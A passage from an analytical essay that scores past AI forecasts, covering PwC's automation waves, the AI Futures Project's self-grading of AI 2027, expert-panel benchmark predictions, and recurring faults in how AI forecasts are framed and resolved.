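Total employment can't show whether PwC's automation forecast was right, because PwC expected new jobs to broadly offset the losses. Suppose a bank has 1,000 employees, with 80 in high-risk jobs to match PwC's 8% for finance in the first wave. If the bank automates all 80 jobs and creates 130 others, it ends up with 1,050 employees. If it automates none and hires 50 people, it also ends up with 1,050.

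More specific measures would help:

| Group | PwC's high-risk share | Possible proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 8% by the early 2020s | Hours that staff spend on calculations and basic software |
| Clerical work | 49% by the late 2020s | Number of clerks, and share of forms that no clerk handles |
| Transport | 52% by the mid-2030s | Share of miles driven with nobody at the wheel |

Transport is the easiest of these to check, and it has hardly changed. Aurora had 20 driverless trucks in September 2026, a negligible part of the American fleet, as PwC expected at this stage. Factory automation hasn't surged either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that industrial robot installations were roughly flat worldwide in 2024 and fell in the United States, Germany and Italy.

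The evidence about office work is less direct. In studies that Stanford HAI cites, AI raised marketing output by 50%, software developers' productivity by 26% and customer support productivity by 14% to 15%. AI changed how people did these tasks, but software and marketing aren't the simple calculations that PwC expected machines to take over first.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) draws on more than a billion job advertisements but doesn't mention the waves. It divides jobs by what AI leaves for people to do. In 22% of advertised jobs, which PwC calls "professionalised", AI takes over the simpler tasks. For example, software screens CVs while a recruiter negotiates contracts. In 52%, which it calls "democratised", AI takes over the more expert tasks. The other 26%, including those of construction labourers and mechanics, have little exposure to AI. Since 2018, advertisements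 have grown by 39% for professionalised jobs and 17% for democratised ones.

Some of these findings fit the waves. Medical secretaries are among the workers whose expertise AI replaces most, and PwC had expected clerical work to change early and manual work to change late, as it still does. But PwC also puts finance managers and software developers in the slower-growing group, although in 2018 it put only 6% of senior officials and managers at high risk even by the mid-2030s. Its example of a democratised job is an inventory clerk who moves stock around the warehouse while software manages it, although in 2018 PwC expected robots to be moving the stock by the late 2020s.

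The job advertisements also don't show how many people employers have replaced, because an employer can advertise a job when someone leaves it. The division into groups relies on a calculation of how AI changes the expertise each job needs. A forecaster could learn something about the second wave from a change in advertisements for clerks, but couldn't use it to confirm that 49% of clerical jobs were at high risk.

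PwC's headcount data seem to contradict fears of mass job losses. PwC says in its introduction that headcount grew twice as much at the companies most exposed to AI as at the least exposed. Its chart shows growth since 2018 of 52.2% at the most exposed companies and 35.7% at the least exposed, or about 1.5 times as much. PwC may mean growth since 2022, which works out at about 20% and 10%.

The comparison can't show that AI created jobs, though. PwC assigns a company's exposure by its industry, so an insurer counts as highly exposed even if it barely uses AI. The data also exclude companies that closed, so they omit any jobs lost because AI drove a company out of business. PwC acknowledges this bias and advises readers to look only at the difference between the groups.

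By contrast, PwC cites a 2025 Stanford study that found a 16% fall in entry-level jobs in fields exposed to AI, and mentions much deeper falls in parts of finance and technology. Of these results, this is the closest to the first wave, which PwC expected to affect finance most. But it concerns young workers and recent AI, so it is weak evidence for a forecast about simple computation across the whole workforce. PwC was broadly right that office work would change before driving, but its percentages remain untested.

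### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project made its scenario easier to check by including numbers and dates. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and expressed each result as a pace. If a quantity takes six months to grow as much as it does in three months in the scenario, the pace is 0.5.

The overall pace was about 65%. The group calculated this by combining the results by category, so that computing power, for example, counted once. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group preferred 65% because they consider measures of what AI can do a better guide to progress than the amount of computing power.

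The pace can also be used to revise the forecast dates. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, those intervals would become 32 to 51 months, giving a range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected slower growth in computing power and staff. Without that adjustment, a pace of 75% would give August 2027 to December 2028, so the choice of average alone moves the end of the range by about seven months.

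The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI scores in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

The result for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the originally published graph. But that graph contained an error, and the horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's speed. A strict judge would use the published graph because readers saw that one, but the corrected version is more useful for deciding how much to trust the model.

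The uplift from AI in software research was also behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the uplift at the time the scenario was published. A later METR study found that AI slowed programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) said the lower estimate arguably made the grade too harsh, because there had still been significant progress over the year.

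In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 70% to 90%. In November, they estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, but time horizons looked far behind. In a typical AI-2027-speed run of the group's 2025 model, the time horizon at an 80% success rate reaches about three work weeks by the end of 2026. The latest reported horizon was about one work week. Models can complete longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%. A single pace can't describe progress when some measures are ahead of the scenario and others are well behind it.

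The group graded its own predictions, which matters most for those without numbers. It expected coding agents to take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. It found little sign of especially heavy use there, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because people were giving agents more autonomy. It was stricter about the race between companies, where it had predicted a lead of three to nine months and found a lead of two months at most. The group published a spreadsheet of its numerical predictions and results, so others can check the calculations or weight the predictions differently.

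An outside grader has less reason to be lenient than a forecaster scoring his own predictions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assesses the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on AI. It marks one claim about open models wrong and leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 unscored until the deadline. Rodney Brooks, by contrast, declared some of his own driverless-car predictions correct before their deadlines.

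### What panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated AI progress in programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

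The benchmark's problems change, so later models could score lower on a different set. The institute says the forecast question will still resolve at 33% or more. The set is also small. A reader points out that GPT-5.2 solved five of its 15 hard problems. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58% could plausibly do that. The result is still a clear miss for the median forecast. In an earlier study, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

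A more optimistic group predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
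| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting figure, the growth rates many of them used would have given at most $19.2 billion.

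OpenAI rated the danger of its models in several areas, and forecasters in the same survey estimated the chance that it would raise each rating during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

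Accuracy on short-term forecasts may also be a poor guide to who is right in the long term. Forecasters who expected machines to master all tasks by 2030 performed about as well on the survey as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark results and still disagree by decades about how soon automation will follow.

Forecasts of distant events are even harder to score. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts. PwC's 2018 forecast, which put its autonomy wave in the mid-2030s, fell in the same range. People will quote such a forecast for most of two decades before anyone can score it.

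### Common faults and their repairs

Organisations sometimes change a measure before a forecast that depends on it resolves. The survey in Epoch AI's analysis also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. Forecasters can prepare for this by saving the original definition, naming a substitute measure in advance and letting an outside judge decide whether the substitute is close enough. The judge should also decide whether a harder test is a fair replacement once AI has passed the original.

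Benchmark forecasts cause a different problem when people treat them as forecasts about jobs. Solving five programming problems is very different from doing a programmer's job. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a large error of this kind. The forecaster had expected time horizons on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seem to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizons are only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. Anyone who forecasts a benchmark score as evidence about jobs should therefore also forecast a result from ordinary work, such as the share of a company's software tasks that agents finish without help.

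Companies that sell AI also supply much of the evidence. OpenAI set the danger ratings that determined the survey questions, and the November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 relies heavily on METR's reading of Anthropic data that outsiders mostly can't see. PwC isn't neutral either, since it advises companies on AI and uses its barometer to urge them to invest in agents. The best remedy would be to give outside evaluators regular access and let them publish enough data for others to check. Until companies allow that, forecasters could publish one date that uses the private evidence and another that leaves it out.

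Striking forecasts get more attention than ordinary ones. The year in the title *AI 2027* became better known than its authors' later medians. Summaries can also draw attention to one striking result. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which says the median superforecaster expects AI to beat superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the full report supports a very different conclusion. Publishing the whole range of answers beside the headline would let readers judge for themselves. Forecasters should also list all their predictions beforehand and grade every one, as the State of AI Report does, so that the misses aren't left out.

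A forecast can also change what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast for 2027, yet they want readers to bring one about. If that condition stays vague, a forecaster could blame any delay on a slowdown. The forecasters could prevent this by stating in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies must take part, before they withdraw the forecast. They could also give the probability of such a pause, which people could score even if the main forecast no longer applied. A useful test of the wording would be whether it clearly includes or excludes OpenAI's 11-day halt in September.
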